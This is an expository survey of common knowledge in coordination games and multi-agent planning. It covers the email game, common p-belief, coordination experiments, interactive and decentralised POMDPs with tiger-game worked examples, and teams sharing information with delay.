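He gives a numerical version of the mail game. One possible type of North is rash and attacks after sending a single message, even though he expects to lose 0.58 by attacking. If South has received one message and replied, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she is facing this type, her expected payoff from attacking is 0.37. More careful players who know that such a South is possible can then attack once they have sent two messages.

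With these payoffs, the 60% could be as low as 37%. This matches the threshold in Strzalecki's model, where a player attacks if the probability that the other reasons one step less is below 63%. In both cases the player needs enough confidence that the other will attack one message earlier than the induction allows. Lederman's solution therefore requires substantial doubt about rationality at some level, but that level can be as high as one likes. The generals can attack even if they are certain that both are rational, and certain that both are certain of it.

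One could add to the story that the generals have common belief in their rationality, and then they could not coordinate. Lederman replies that this would no longer be paradoxical, because the strong intuition is that it makes sense for people to attack after several messages, and people can be rational without having common belief that they are. He considers common knowledge of rationality a technical assumption that makes models easier to solve. He leaves open whether some other common knowledge assumption is to blame in this case.

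### Close enough to common knowledge

If dozens of levels of knowledge are not enough to make attacking safe, counting levels is a poor way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure, common *p*-belief, in 1989. *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2017) defines an event as common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to the event being true and everyone else giving it at least *p*, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this is common belief.

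In the mail game with *e* at 0.1, the enemy's weakness never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.47. A general who has had no reply assigns a probability of 0.47 to the last message having arrived, however many messages have been sent. To attack, a general needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will too.

The two players do much better if a mediator informs them symmetrically. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that they can then coordinate if messages get lost rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each general one message if the enemy is weak, and each message gets lost with probability 0.1. A general who receives a message is 90% sure that the other has too. If both plan to attack on receiving a message, attacking then has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the plan is an equilibrium. It remains one for any loss rate below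 one third.

When both of the mediator's messages arrive, the generals have common 0.9-belief that the enemy is weak, even though neither *knows* that the other has heard. After a long exchange of emails, they know far more about each other's knowledge but are much less able to coordinate an attack.

Monderer and Samet proved that if a fact is common *p*-belief for a *p* close enough to 1, the players can act as they would in an equilibrium with common knowledge, and none of them could gain much by doing something else. An agent therefore needs to be confident enough, but not certain, about what the other believes at every level. How confident it needs to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong.

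### Small changes in distant beliefs

In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the mail game is not an isolated case. For any action that is rationalizable for a player, one can change the player's beliefs so that it becomes the only rationalizable action, while changing the beliefs at the first ten levels, or the first million, as little as one likes. The proof assumes that the players do not rule out any payoffs, so that for every action there are conceivable circumstances in which it would be best whatever the others did.

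For the generals, this means that two kinds of situation come very close to common knowledge of the enemy's weakness. In one, as in the mail game, only holding is rationalizable. In the other, only attacking is, perhaps because of a very remote suspicion that the enemy is so weak that one division could win alone. Nobody could tell these situations apart by asking the generals what they believe, since their answers would be almost the same through many levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. A theorist who predicts one of the two equilibria is therefore relying on beliefs that no one can observe.

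Chen and colleagues worked out which errors in a model of players' beliefs are harmless. They proved in their main theorem that a model's predictions are roughly right in every game the players might face only if its error stays below one small limit at every level of belief. A model that treats the enemy's weakness as common knowledge after fifty emails fails this test, because it is right about dozens of levels but badly wrong about later ones.

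Chen and colleagues found that even if players' beliefs seem to fit a model with a common prior, there are always beliefs very close to these that do not, and in some games only a model without a common prior will predict accurately. They conclude that whether a common prior is a good enough approximation has to be judged case by case.

Common knowledge matters less if players reason only a few steps. In Strzalecki's model, if players put enough weight on others who reason far fewer steps than they do, a large number of messages has the same effect as common knowledge. Very high levels of beliefs about others' beliefs then don't affect what anyone does. An agent facing such players should focus more on how many levels they use than on what they believe at the fiftieth level.

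### What people do with shared knowledge

Colin Camerer, an economist, reported an experiment in 2003 in which people played a version of the mail game several times, with a new partner each time and a limit on the number of messages. According to Strzalecki's description of the results, people were more likely to attack when they had received more messages. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. But with practice, people wanted more messages before they would attack, until they wanted more than the limit allowed and stopped coordinating. They began by playing as Lederman and Rubinstein thought sensible people would, and moved closer to the theory's prediction as they gained experience. They may have thought harder about the game, or they may have learned that other players were becoming more cautious.

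Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, compared different levels of knowledge directly. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a butcher or a baker in a market, and each had to decide whether to try to work with the other. A baker who made hot dog buns, for instance, needed a butcher who made hot dogs. The participants learned the day's price in one of four ways:

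- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no idea whether the butcher had heard it.
- In two groups with shared knowledge, the messenger also told the baker something about what the butcher knew.
- With common knowledge, a public loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% of people with private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of those with shared knowledge. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, which gives them licence to coordinate.

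In 2019 Peters and colleagues repeated the work of Thomas and colleagues with 247 participants. The share who chose to work together was 39% at the lowest level of knowledge, 43% and 55% at the next two, and 70% with common knowledge. The levels ranked in the same order as in the original, and chance would rarely produce differences this large (*p* = 0.002). But participants at the lowest level took the risk of working together much more often than in the original, and the researchers had to exclude 345 other participants. The replication is therefore better evidence that common knowledge makes people more likely to work together than of how large the effect is.

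People also seem to recognise common knowledge by noticing that an event is public, as Kets's theory suggests. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons in which two security guards see a student spill coffee in a library. They asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief with eighteen layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes". When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that he would. When each guard had seen the spill without seeing the other guard, 17.5% still agreed, although nothing in the cartoon justified it. The study measured what people think others believe, and participants had nothing at stake in their answers.

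Bolander and colleagues tested what happens when such mistakes are expensive. In their game, two colleagues come to work by bus, ten minutes apart, some time between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and the office. They do best if they meet in the canteen, which they can do only if both arrive before 9:00. Each player started with $10. If both made the same choice and were confident about it, they lost a cent or two each. If their choices differed, a player could lose up to $9.21.

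Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that the other may have arrived at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but also that the other may have arrived at 8:50 and not know this. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. The only completely safe rule is for both players to always go to the office, which would have left each of them with $9.80 after ten rounds.

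The 680 people who played online kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. Across the online players and two groups of students, about 90% chose the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. Nearly half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 made different choices. Players did not switch to the safe rule after losing money. Asked what time the two players could have agreed on in advance as safe for the canteen, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. 89% thought that someone who arrived at 8:10 would have common knowledge that both were in time, though some of them may have been using the term in its everyday sense.

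These players misunderstood the game, but most of their choices were sensible given what the others were doing. If a player arrived at 8:40, the colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 would almost certainly go to the canteen, and one who arrived at 8:50 would go there about half the time. A player who chose the canteen therefore had at least a 70% chance of matching the colleague's choice. A player who had worked through the whole argument and gone to the office would have had at most a 30% chance.

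## Planning while tracking what others believe

The two generals exchanged messages and then made a single choice. A patrolling robot or a company in a long price war has to choose repeatedly, and each choice affects the situation and what the agent sees next. Such an agent has to keep updating its beliefs, including those about what the others now believe.

### One agent and a hidden state

The standard model for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes an agent that acts over time on a state it sees only through noisy signals. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, list its parts:

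- the states the world may be in
- the actions open to the agent
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each new state after an action
- the observations the agent may receive
- an observation function *O*, which gives the probability of each observation in the new state
- a reward for each action in each state

The agent keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it works out a new belief *b′*:

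*b′*(*s′*) = *β* · *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

The sum over the old states *s* gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor *O* corrects this prediction using the observation, and *β* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The challenger with an old sighting of its rival made only the prediction, because it received no new observation.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice. One can therefore treat the belief as the state, which turns the problem into one with nothing hidden. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives this as standard theory.

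The usual example is the tiger game, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra used in 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. On each turn, the agent opens a door or listens. It gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After anyone opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door.

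If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. On the last turn this beats listening only if *p* is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.85, so opening the door would be worth −6.5. A second raises *p* to 0.97, so opening it would be worth 6.7. An agent with three turns should listen twice, open a door if both growls came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. This earns 2.7 on average, whereas opening a door at random on the first turn would lose an average of 45.

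Larger problems are much harder. Planning for a fixed number of turns is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of turns, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Practical programs approximate the best plan, for example by planning only for a sample of the beliefs the agent might reach.

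### Teams with a shared reward

A decentralised POMDP extends the model to a team. As Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) describe it in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, each agent has its own actions and observations, and the whole team receives a single reward that depends on everyone's actions. A solution is a joint policy, which tells each agent what to do after every history of actions and observations it might have. Typically a central planner works out the joint policy in advance and gives each agent its part.

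An agent with teammates needs more than a belief about the state to choose well, because its best action depends on what its teammates will do, and that depends on observations it has not seen. The planner therefore has to consider every agent's possible histories together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose two agents play the tiger game and hear only growls. A plan for three turns must specify an action for seven situations: the start, two possible growls after the first turn, and four possible pairs of growls after the second. With three actions available, each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 plans, so there are about 4.8 million pairs of plans for three turns and more than 200 trillion for four.

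Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a fixed number of turns is NEXP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that the difficulty drops to that of an ordinary POMDP if the agents can share all their actions and observations perfectly and without penalty, because one planner can then control them all from a single belief. If communication carries a penalty or is unreliable, the problem is generally as hard as before.

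### An agent that models the other

Rivals and strangers will not follow someone else's plan for them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP instead models the decision of one agent, *i*, choosing how to act toward another, *j*.

The simplest approach would be to treat *j* as noise. In the tiger game, *i* could assume that *j* opens each door 10% of the time and listens otherwise, and build this into the transition function. But *i* could then learn nothing about *j*, and would predict the same behavior whether *j* had just heard five growls or none.

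In an interactive POMDP, *i* has beliefs about combinations of a physical state and a model of *j*. Some models are simple rules, such as "*j* picks every action equally often". In others, *j* has its own beliefs and preferences and chooses its best action. A model of this second kind is a type in Harsanyi's sense. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can see the other's model or change it directly, so *i* can change what *j* believes only by doing something that *j* might notice.

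After *i* has acted and received an observation, it updates its belief as follows:

1. **Predict *j*'s action.** For each model of *j*, agent *i* solves the decision problem that *j* would face if the model were right. If several actions are equally good for *j*, it treats them as equally likely.
2. **Update the physical state.** It works out where the world may have gone, given its own action and each action that *j* might have taken.
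3. **Simulate what *j* observed.** For each new state, it works out how likely *j* was to receive each possible observation.
4. **Update *j*'s belief.** It applies the belief update that *j* would have made after each of those observations, and puts the result into its model of *j*.
5. **Correct for its own observation.** It gives more weight to combinations that made its own observation likely, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

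In symbols, with *m* for a model of *j* and *a* for the two agents' actions together,

*b′*(*s′*, *m′*) = *β* Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) Σ Pr(*aⱼ* | *m*) · *Oᵢ*(*oᵢ* | *s′*, *a*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · Σ *Oⱼ*(*oⱼ* | *s′*, *a*) · [*m* becomes *m′*].

The three sums run over the old combinations, *j*'s actions and *j*'s observations. The bracket is 1 if that action and observation would take *j* from model *m* to model *m′*, and 0 if not. Agent *i* then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining turns, averaging over what it predicts *j* will do.

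Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer to compute agent *i*'s best response to whatever it thinks agent *j* will do, rather than look for an equilibrium. A game may have many equilibria, and an equilibrium gives a player no guidance if that player expects another to depart from it. However, the best response is only as good as the models that *i* starts with.

### The two-agent tiger problem

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the tiger game, both agents face the same pair of doors. Each agent's payoffs are the same as if it were alone, so *j*'s choices affect *i* only by moving the tiger. An agent that listens also hears whether a door creaked. If *j* opens a door, *i* hears that door creak 90% of the time. If *j* listens, *i* hears silence 90% of the time and a false creak otherwise.

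Suppose that *i* does not know where the tiger is, and knows that *j* does not know either. Agent *i* listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. At a belief of 0.5, *j*'s best action is to listen, so *i* is certain that *j* listened and that the tiger has not moved. If *j* heard a growl from the left, its own probability for the left door is now 0.85, and if it heard one from the right, it is 0.15. This leaves four combinations:

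| Tiger | *j*'s probability for left | Before *i* uses its own growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent *i* is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, as it would be if *i* were alone. It also gives a probability of 0.745 that *j* thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left, because the growl *i* heard from the left is evidence of what *j* heard.

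This can change *i*'s choice. Suppose that *j* is short-sighted and opens a door as soon as it is more than 90% sure. (This is a variation on Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's game, in which both agents plan for the same number of turns.) Both agents listen again, and *i* hears another growl from the left and no creak. With two turns left, *i* can open the right door now, or listen once more and open a door on the last turn if it is sure enough.

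| What *i* assumes about *j* | Probability of tiger on left | Open now | Listen once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no *j* | 0.97 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| *j* is noise, and opens a door 20% of the time | 0.95 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| *j* opens a door once it is 90% sure | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.2 at most |

The first two agents would wait for a third growl. The third agent works out that *j* has also listened twice, and that there is a 74.5% chance *j* heard both growls from the same side. If so, *j* is about to open a door and the tiger will move, so *i* should act on what it knows before then.

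An agent that waited would lose about 1.9 on average. It would often hear a third growl from the left after the tiger had moved, add it to the two earlier growls without knowing that those were out of date, and open the right door with far too much confidence.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared an agent *i* that models another agent *j* with one that treats *j* as noise. With one turn to play, they do equally well, because nothing *j* does can matter later. With two turns, the modelling agent does better, but only because it knows that *j* will behave differently on the last turn. Tracking *j*'s beliefs starts to help when there are three turns. In one case, *i* begins with no information about *j*'s belief, listens, and hears a growl and no creak. It then gives a probability of 0.97 that *j* will listen on the next turn, while the agent that treats *j* as noise still gives 0.8.

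Creaks are useful in the same way. If *i* has no idea where the tiger is and thinks there is a 20% chance that *j* is opening a door, a creak raises this estimate to 70% and silence lowers it to just over 1%. After a creak, *i* should mostly disregard earlier growls. It can also infer that *j* has lost track of the tiger and will not open a door for the next two turns. Two new growls from the same side are then enough for *i* to act on, even if they contradict its initial belief.

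### The cost of modelling a modeller

In this example, *i* had beliefs about *j*, but *j* had none about *i*. If *j* also models *i*, then *i* needs a model of *j*'s model of *i*, which leads to the infinite regress that worried Harsanyi. Agents with infinitely nested beliefs cannot in general compute their updates exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite depth. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents at levels 0 and 1, and so on.

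The work still grows quickly, because an agent that considers at most *M* models at each level has to solve roughly *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs to plan at level *l*. With ten models at each of three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs. Each is in the same class of difficulty as a single-agent POMDP, so on paper this looks easier than planning for a decentralised team, but the two tasks are different. A level-3 agent looks only for its own best response to a short list of models, while the team's planner has to find the best combination of everyone's policies.

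The more serious objection is that the bottom level is arbitrary. In the tiger game, the 10% chance that *j* opens each door rests on two assumptions: that *j*'s belief is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that *j* opens a door only if it is at least 90% sure. A different starting guess would give different predictions at every level above. Strzalecki's generals had the same problem, because whether they could attack depended on what the shallowest reasoners did.

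Each agent in such a hierarchy also believes that it reasons more deeply than the other, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* points out. Two level-1 agents who meet will each wrongly take the other for level 0. An agent with a limit on its depth may therefore fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and raising the limit does not solve the problem. An agent that always chose perfectly would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to impossibility results much like those about the grain of truth.

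### Cheaper ways to track beliefs

An agent can reduce computation by replacing exact probabilities with a sample of guesses, called particles. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) adapts the particle filter, a standard method for a single agent. In the standard method, each particle is a possible state. The agent updates every particle by simulating what might have happened, then gives more weight to those that made its observation likely. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate likely guesses and drop unlikely ones.

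In the interactive version, each particle also contains a model of the other agent, whose belief is itself a set of particles. To move one particle forward, the program has to predict the other agent's action, simulate what that agent observed, and run the filter again on its particles. This focuses the work on the most likely possibilities, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz report that it reduced computation on standard test problems and on a larger one about reconnaissance drones. But with 100 particles at each level, one level of nesting requires 10,000 particles (100 × 100), and two levels require a million. Their error bounds also apply to only one level of nesting.

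A second approach does without the bottom level. In *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling considered teams in which each agent knows how the others turn beliefs into actions. After a few turns, each agent could have had only a finite number of histories. From the probability of each history, a program can calculate what an agent with that history would believe, what it would believe about the others' beliefs, and so on to any depth. The program can store the finite list of histories and calculate the higher levels only when an agent's choice depends on them.

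The list of histories grows exponentially unless the program trims it. Zettlemoyer and colleagues' program does this in three ways that lose nothing:

- It drops histories that everyone knows to be impossible.
- It merges histories that would leave an agent with the same beliefs. For example, two left growls and one right growl carry the same information in any order.
- It starts afresh when all the agents are sure to have the same beliefs about the present state, as when everyone knows that the tiger has just moved.

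The researchers tested this on a tiger game in which one agent can hear growls but not open doors, and the other can open doors but hears only the first agent's signals. The listener never sees what the opener does, so to know when old growls are no longer useful, it has to track whether the opener has become confident enough to act. Each update took a fraction of a second with all three kinds of trimming, and that time grew only when the researchers switched off any one of them.

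The program also solved the muddy children puzzle, a standard problem about common knowledge. Some children have mud on their foreheads. They can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and it is common knowledge that at least one is muddy. Each child raises a hand after working out that their own forehead is muddy. A single muddy child sees only clean foreheads and raises a hand in the first round. If nobody does, at least two children must be muddy. If exactly two are, each sees only one other muddy child and raises a hand in the second round. In general, *m* muddy children all raise their hands in round *m*. The program reproduced this exactly with up to ten children, taking a few seconds per round.

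The program did less well when two robots had to push boxes around a grid and their moves sometimes failed. Exact tracking became too slow after five steps. When Zettlemoyer and colleagues let the program discard unlikely histories and keep about a hundred, it ran fast enough and stayed fairly accurate.

All of this depends on the agents' policies being common knowledge. That is reasonable for robots from the same laboratory, but a rival would usually keep its policy secret. The agents must also share one model of the world. This is much like assuming a common prior, which Milch and Koller (2000) identify as a limitation of their own method, based on influence diagrams, in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*. The program only tracks beliefs, so someone has to supply the policies.

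A third approach is to train a neural network to suggest which possibilities are worth considering. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tests this with two simulated agents in a grid of 400 squares. One agent, Alice, wants to put two particular blocks, out of ten, next to each other. The other, Bob, wants either to help or hinder her, but has to work out which two blocks she wants. An observer watches both and tries to infer Bob's goal, which requires working out what Bob thinks Alice is doing.

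Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has 2, so exact reasoning has to consider 90 combinations. With the network's suggestions, the observer was about as accurate after considering only 6. By itself, the network identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but random guessing would be right only about 2% of the time, and the observer checked each suggestion against what the agents had done. When the observer picked possibilities at random instead, it was much less accurate. A network that predicted Bob's goal directly from his movements, without explicit reasoning about Alice, also did badly.

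The agents in these tests planned exactly as the observer's model assumed, so the experiment shows how much work a network can save when the model is right, but not how well the method performs when the model is wrong.

Some systems drop explicit beliefs. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training AI systems to work with people, has the system practise with a fixed set of partners from the level below. A network condenses the history of each interaction into a list of numbers, which replaces beliefs about the partner. This is fast, but it can be hard to tell what such a list represents. Jha and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier system that learned end to end, which could choose actions for an agent with a known goal but could not infer the goal from the actions or report its uncertainty.

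### Teammates whose beliefs have diverged

Members of a team may start with the same beliefs but come to hold different ones because each sees different things. Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, studied two simulated robots that look for fires and can exchange only some of their observations. Earlier work by Kundu and colleagues focused on getting such robots to choose the same joint action, but robots can agree on an action that neither would choose if they pooled what they knew.

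An example with invented starting beliefs shows how this happens. Two robots stand together, and each can move right or down. Their goal is to look where they are most uncertain. Each look is correct 75% of the time, as in the experiments. At first, both robots gave the right-hand cell a 50% chance of being on fire and the lower cell an 85% chance. Each has since looked at the right-hand cell once without sharing the result.

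A robot that saw no fire now gives the right-hand cell a 25% chance of burning. It is still less certain about this cell than about the lower one, so it proposes that both robots go right. The other robot proposes the same, whatever it saw. But if neither saw a fire, their combined observations lower the chance to 10%, and the robots would do better to look at the lower cell.

Shimron and Indelman's method has each robot reason about what the other may have seen:

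1. The robot lists the observations that the other might have made, with their probabilities. For each one, it works out which joint action would be best given everything the two robots would then know between them.
2. It picks the action that is most likely to be best. If even this action's probability is too low, it asks to communicate.
3. It goes through the same reasoning from the other robot's side, for each thing the other might have seen, to find out how likely the other is to pick the same action.
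4. If the two robots are likely enough to agree, it estimates how much its information falls short of the pooled information, and communicates if the gap is large.

In the example, the two robots saw the same thing with probability 0.625, and going down is best whenever they did. Both can work this out, so they both go down without communicating, and they are correct 62.5% of the time. If each had considered only its own observation, both would have gone right and been correct 37.5% of the time.

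To find the chance that both robots choose the best action, Shimron and Indelman multiply the chance that an action is best by the chance that the other robot will pick it. The product is correct only if the two events are independent. Both depend on what the other robot saw, so the result can be too high or too low.

They tested the method on a 16-cell grid, with two unshared observations per robot and four rounds of planning. The return measures how certain the robots are about the fires at the end, based on all their data combined. Values closer to zero are better.

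| Method | Mismatched choices | Communication | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
| Never communicate | 50% ± 25% | 0% | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| Kundu and colleagues | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
| Shimron and Indelman | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| The same, communicating more readily | 25% ± 25% | 62.5% ± 12.5% | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

Shimron and Indelman's experiment is better evidence that robots can do about as well with an eighth of the communication than that one method is superior. They conclude that their method outperforms the others, and the averages favor it, but the largest difference in return is 0.15 and every margin is at least 0.39. The fall in mismatched choices is larger, but it also lies within wide margins, and Kundu and colleagues' method achieved the same fall.

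Asmar and Kochenderfer let agents communicate on every turn, but only to suggest what the team should do. If a friend suggests a restaurant, you can infer that she thinks it is open and not too expensive, even though she hasn't told you so. In the same way, an agent keeps a list of beliefs that its teammate might hold and crosses out any that would have led to a different suggestion. It then combines what remains with its own belief, by multiplying the probabilities that the two beliefs give to each state and rescaling. If two agents are each 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, the combined belief is 97%, the same as for one agent who heard both growls. (This works because neither had any reason to favour a door beforehand. Multiplying counts information that both already had twice.)

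Asmar and Kochenderfer ran each of their test problems 2,000 times. The scores below are average rewards for two agents. In the "ignore" column, each agent plans as if it controlled the whole team, carries out its own part of that plan, and ignores the other agent's suggestions. The last column gives the best result they found in other researchers' work on teams that cannot communicate.

| Problem | Share all observations | Suggestions only | Ignore suggestions | Best published without communication |
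|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger game with a shared reward | 59.5 | 58.5 | −68.1 | 13.5 |
| Pushing boxes | 222.9 | 223.0 | 163.6 | 224.4 |
| Mars rovers, unknown start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 15.3 | – |
| Meeting in a grid of 27 cells | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | – |

In the tiger game, suggestions were nearly as good as sharing everything. In the box-pushing problem, agents with a good joint policy didn't need to communicate. Suggestions helped less in the rover and grid problems, where many different beliefs lead to the same suggestion, so hearing it rules out fewer of them. When agents also indicated which part of their policy the suggestion came from, which narrows down their beliefs further, the scores rose to 23.9 for the rovers and 2.0 for the grid, almost as high as with full sharing.

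An agent can read a suggestion correctly only if it knows how its teammate turns beliefs into suggestions. In these experiments every agent had an exact copy of the others' policies, and Asmar and Kochenderfer leave open what happens when the copies are wrong. An agent with a wrong copy could rule out the belief its teammate actually holds and keep one the teammate does not hold. The experiments also assumed that every message arrives intact and before the next choice, but real teammates often have to act on outdated information.

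## Acting on late news about the others

A robot whose camera images arrive half a second late can estimate where everything has moved since. If it works alongside other robots, it also has to estimate what they did in that half second, which depends on what information had reached them. Delay therefore affects a group differently from a single agent, and its effects depend on whether the others are teammates, strangers in a crowd or partners who meet repeatedly.

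### Teams that share their observations late

Suppose two radio stations belong to one company and use the same channel. In each period, each station either has a message to send or doesn't. If exactly one station transmits, its message gets through and the company earns 1. If both transmit, the signals interfere and the company earns nothing. Each station knows at once whether it has a message, but finds out one period late whether the other had one.

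A station stays silent when it has nothing to send. When it has a message, it should transmit only if the other station is unlikely to transmit too.

The control theorists Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed a way to solve such problems, the common-information method. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, explain that it relies on a fictitious extra agent, the coordinator, who knows only what every member of the team knows. It works like this:

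1. Split each agent's information into a common part and a private part. For the stations, the common part is who had a message and who transmitted in every past period. A station's private part is whether it has a message now.
2. From the common part, the coordinator forms a belief about the state of the world and about what each agent privately knows.
3. The coordinator gives each agent a rule that turns its private information into an action, such as "transmit if you have a message". It cannot choose the actions directly, because it does not have the private information.
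4. The agents follow their rules. When new common information arrives, the coordinator updates its belief and issues new rules.

This turns the team's problem into a POMDP for one agent, the coordinator, whose actions are rules. The team doesn't need to appoint a coordinator, because every member has the common information and can calculate the same rules.

Suppose that neither station had anything left to send last period, and that a new message has since arrived at station A with probability 0.8 and at station B with probability 0.6. If both stations transmit whenever they have a message, exactly one will transmit with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. If only A may transmit, a message gets through with probability 0.8. If the coordinator considers only the present period, it should therefore tell B to stay silent even if B has a message. If each station instead had a message with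 probability 0.3, the probability of success would be 0.42 with both allowed to transmit and 0.3 with only one allowed. Letting both transmit is better when each is less than 50% likely to have a message.

### Why one period of delay is easier than several

With a delay of *d* periods, each station knows what the other had up to *d* periods ago. Its private information now covers its own last *d* periods, and a rule may give a different action for each possible value of that information.

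The number of rules grows very fast as the delay gets longer. With a delay of one period, a station with a message can either transmit or stay silent, so the coordinator has four pairs of rules to compare. With a delay of three, the station also knows whether it had a message in each of the two previous periods. That makes four possible histories and 16 possible rules, so the coordinator has 256 pairs to compare. With a delay of five, it has more than four billion pairs.

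A longer delay also changes what the stations can learn from each other's actions. Suppose that B was silent last period. A would like to know whether B had a message, because an unsent message stays in the queue. What A should believe depends on the rule B was following. If B's rule was to transmit whenever it had a message, its silence shows that it had none, but if its rule was to stay silent whatever happened, A learns nothing from the silence.

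This difficulty doesn't arise when the delay is one period. By the time A chooses again, it has learned directly whether B had a message last period, and it learns nothing more from B's rule. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues call this property strategy independence of beliefs in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012). They show that it holds when players share everything one period late, and note that it fails for longer delays.

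A team can cope with the failure because the coordinator knows which rules it gave out and can interpret every silence correctly. The coordinator may also choose a rule partly for what the resulting action will reveal to the others, which control theorists call signalling.

### When the players are rivals

Now suppose the stations belong to competing companies, and each earns 1 only for its own messages. B can now choose its own rule. If the delay is two periods or more, B might transmit a blank signal so that A thinks B is busy and holds back later. A has to guess B's rule to know what the signal means, and B's best rule depends on how A will interpret the signal.

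This circularity rules out the usual way of solving long games, which is to start with the last period and work backwards. What players should do in the last period depends on what they believe by then. With a long delay, those beliefs depend on the rules the players followed earlier, which have not yet been worked out.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that a game can be solved backwards from its last period if beliefs don't depend on players' past decision rules. Each period then becomes a small Harsanyi-style Bayesian game in which a player's type is its private information. The result covers games in which rivals share everything one period late. It also covers some games with longer delays, if only one player can affect the state of the world and that player shares its observations within one period. The other player can then wait longer to share its observations, because its actions neither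 change the state nor need interpreting.

Tang and colleagues studied competition between teams, such as fleets of self-driving cars from rival companies. Everyone sees all the actions, but each car sees only its own state and shares it with its fleet *d* periods later. The record of past actions keeps growing, so it is easier for the cars to act on a summary of it. They show that an equilibrium always exists if the cars summarise only what their own team knows privately. If the cars also summarise the history that everyone shares, an equilibrium may not exist, because some equilibria need players to tailor their actions to what has happened more finely than a summary allows.

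### Teams that learn to act under delay

Robots that learn by trial and error can have observation delays, where they see things late, and action delays, where their commands take effect late. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) prove that the two delays are equivalent problems for a team with a shared reward.

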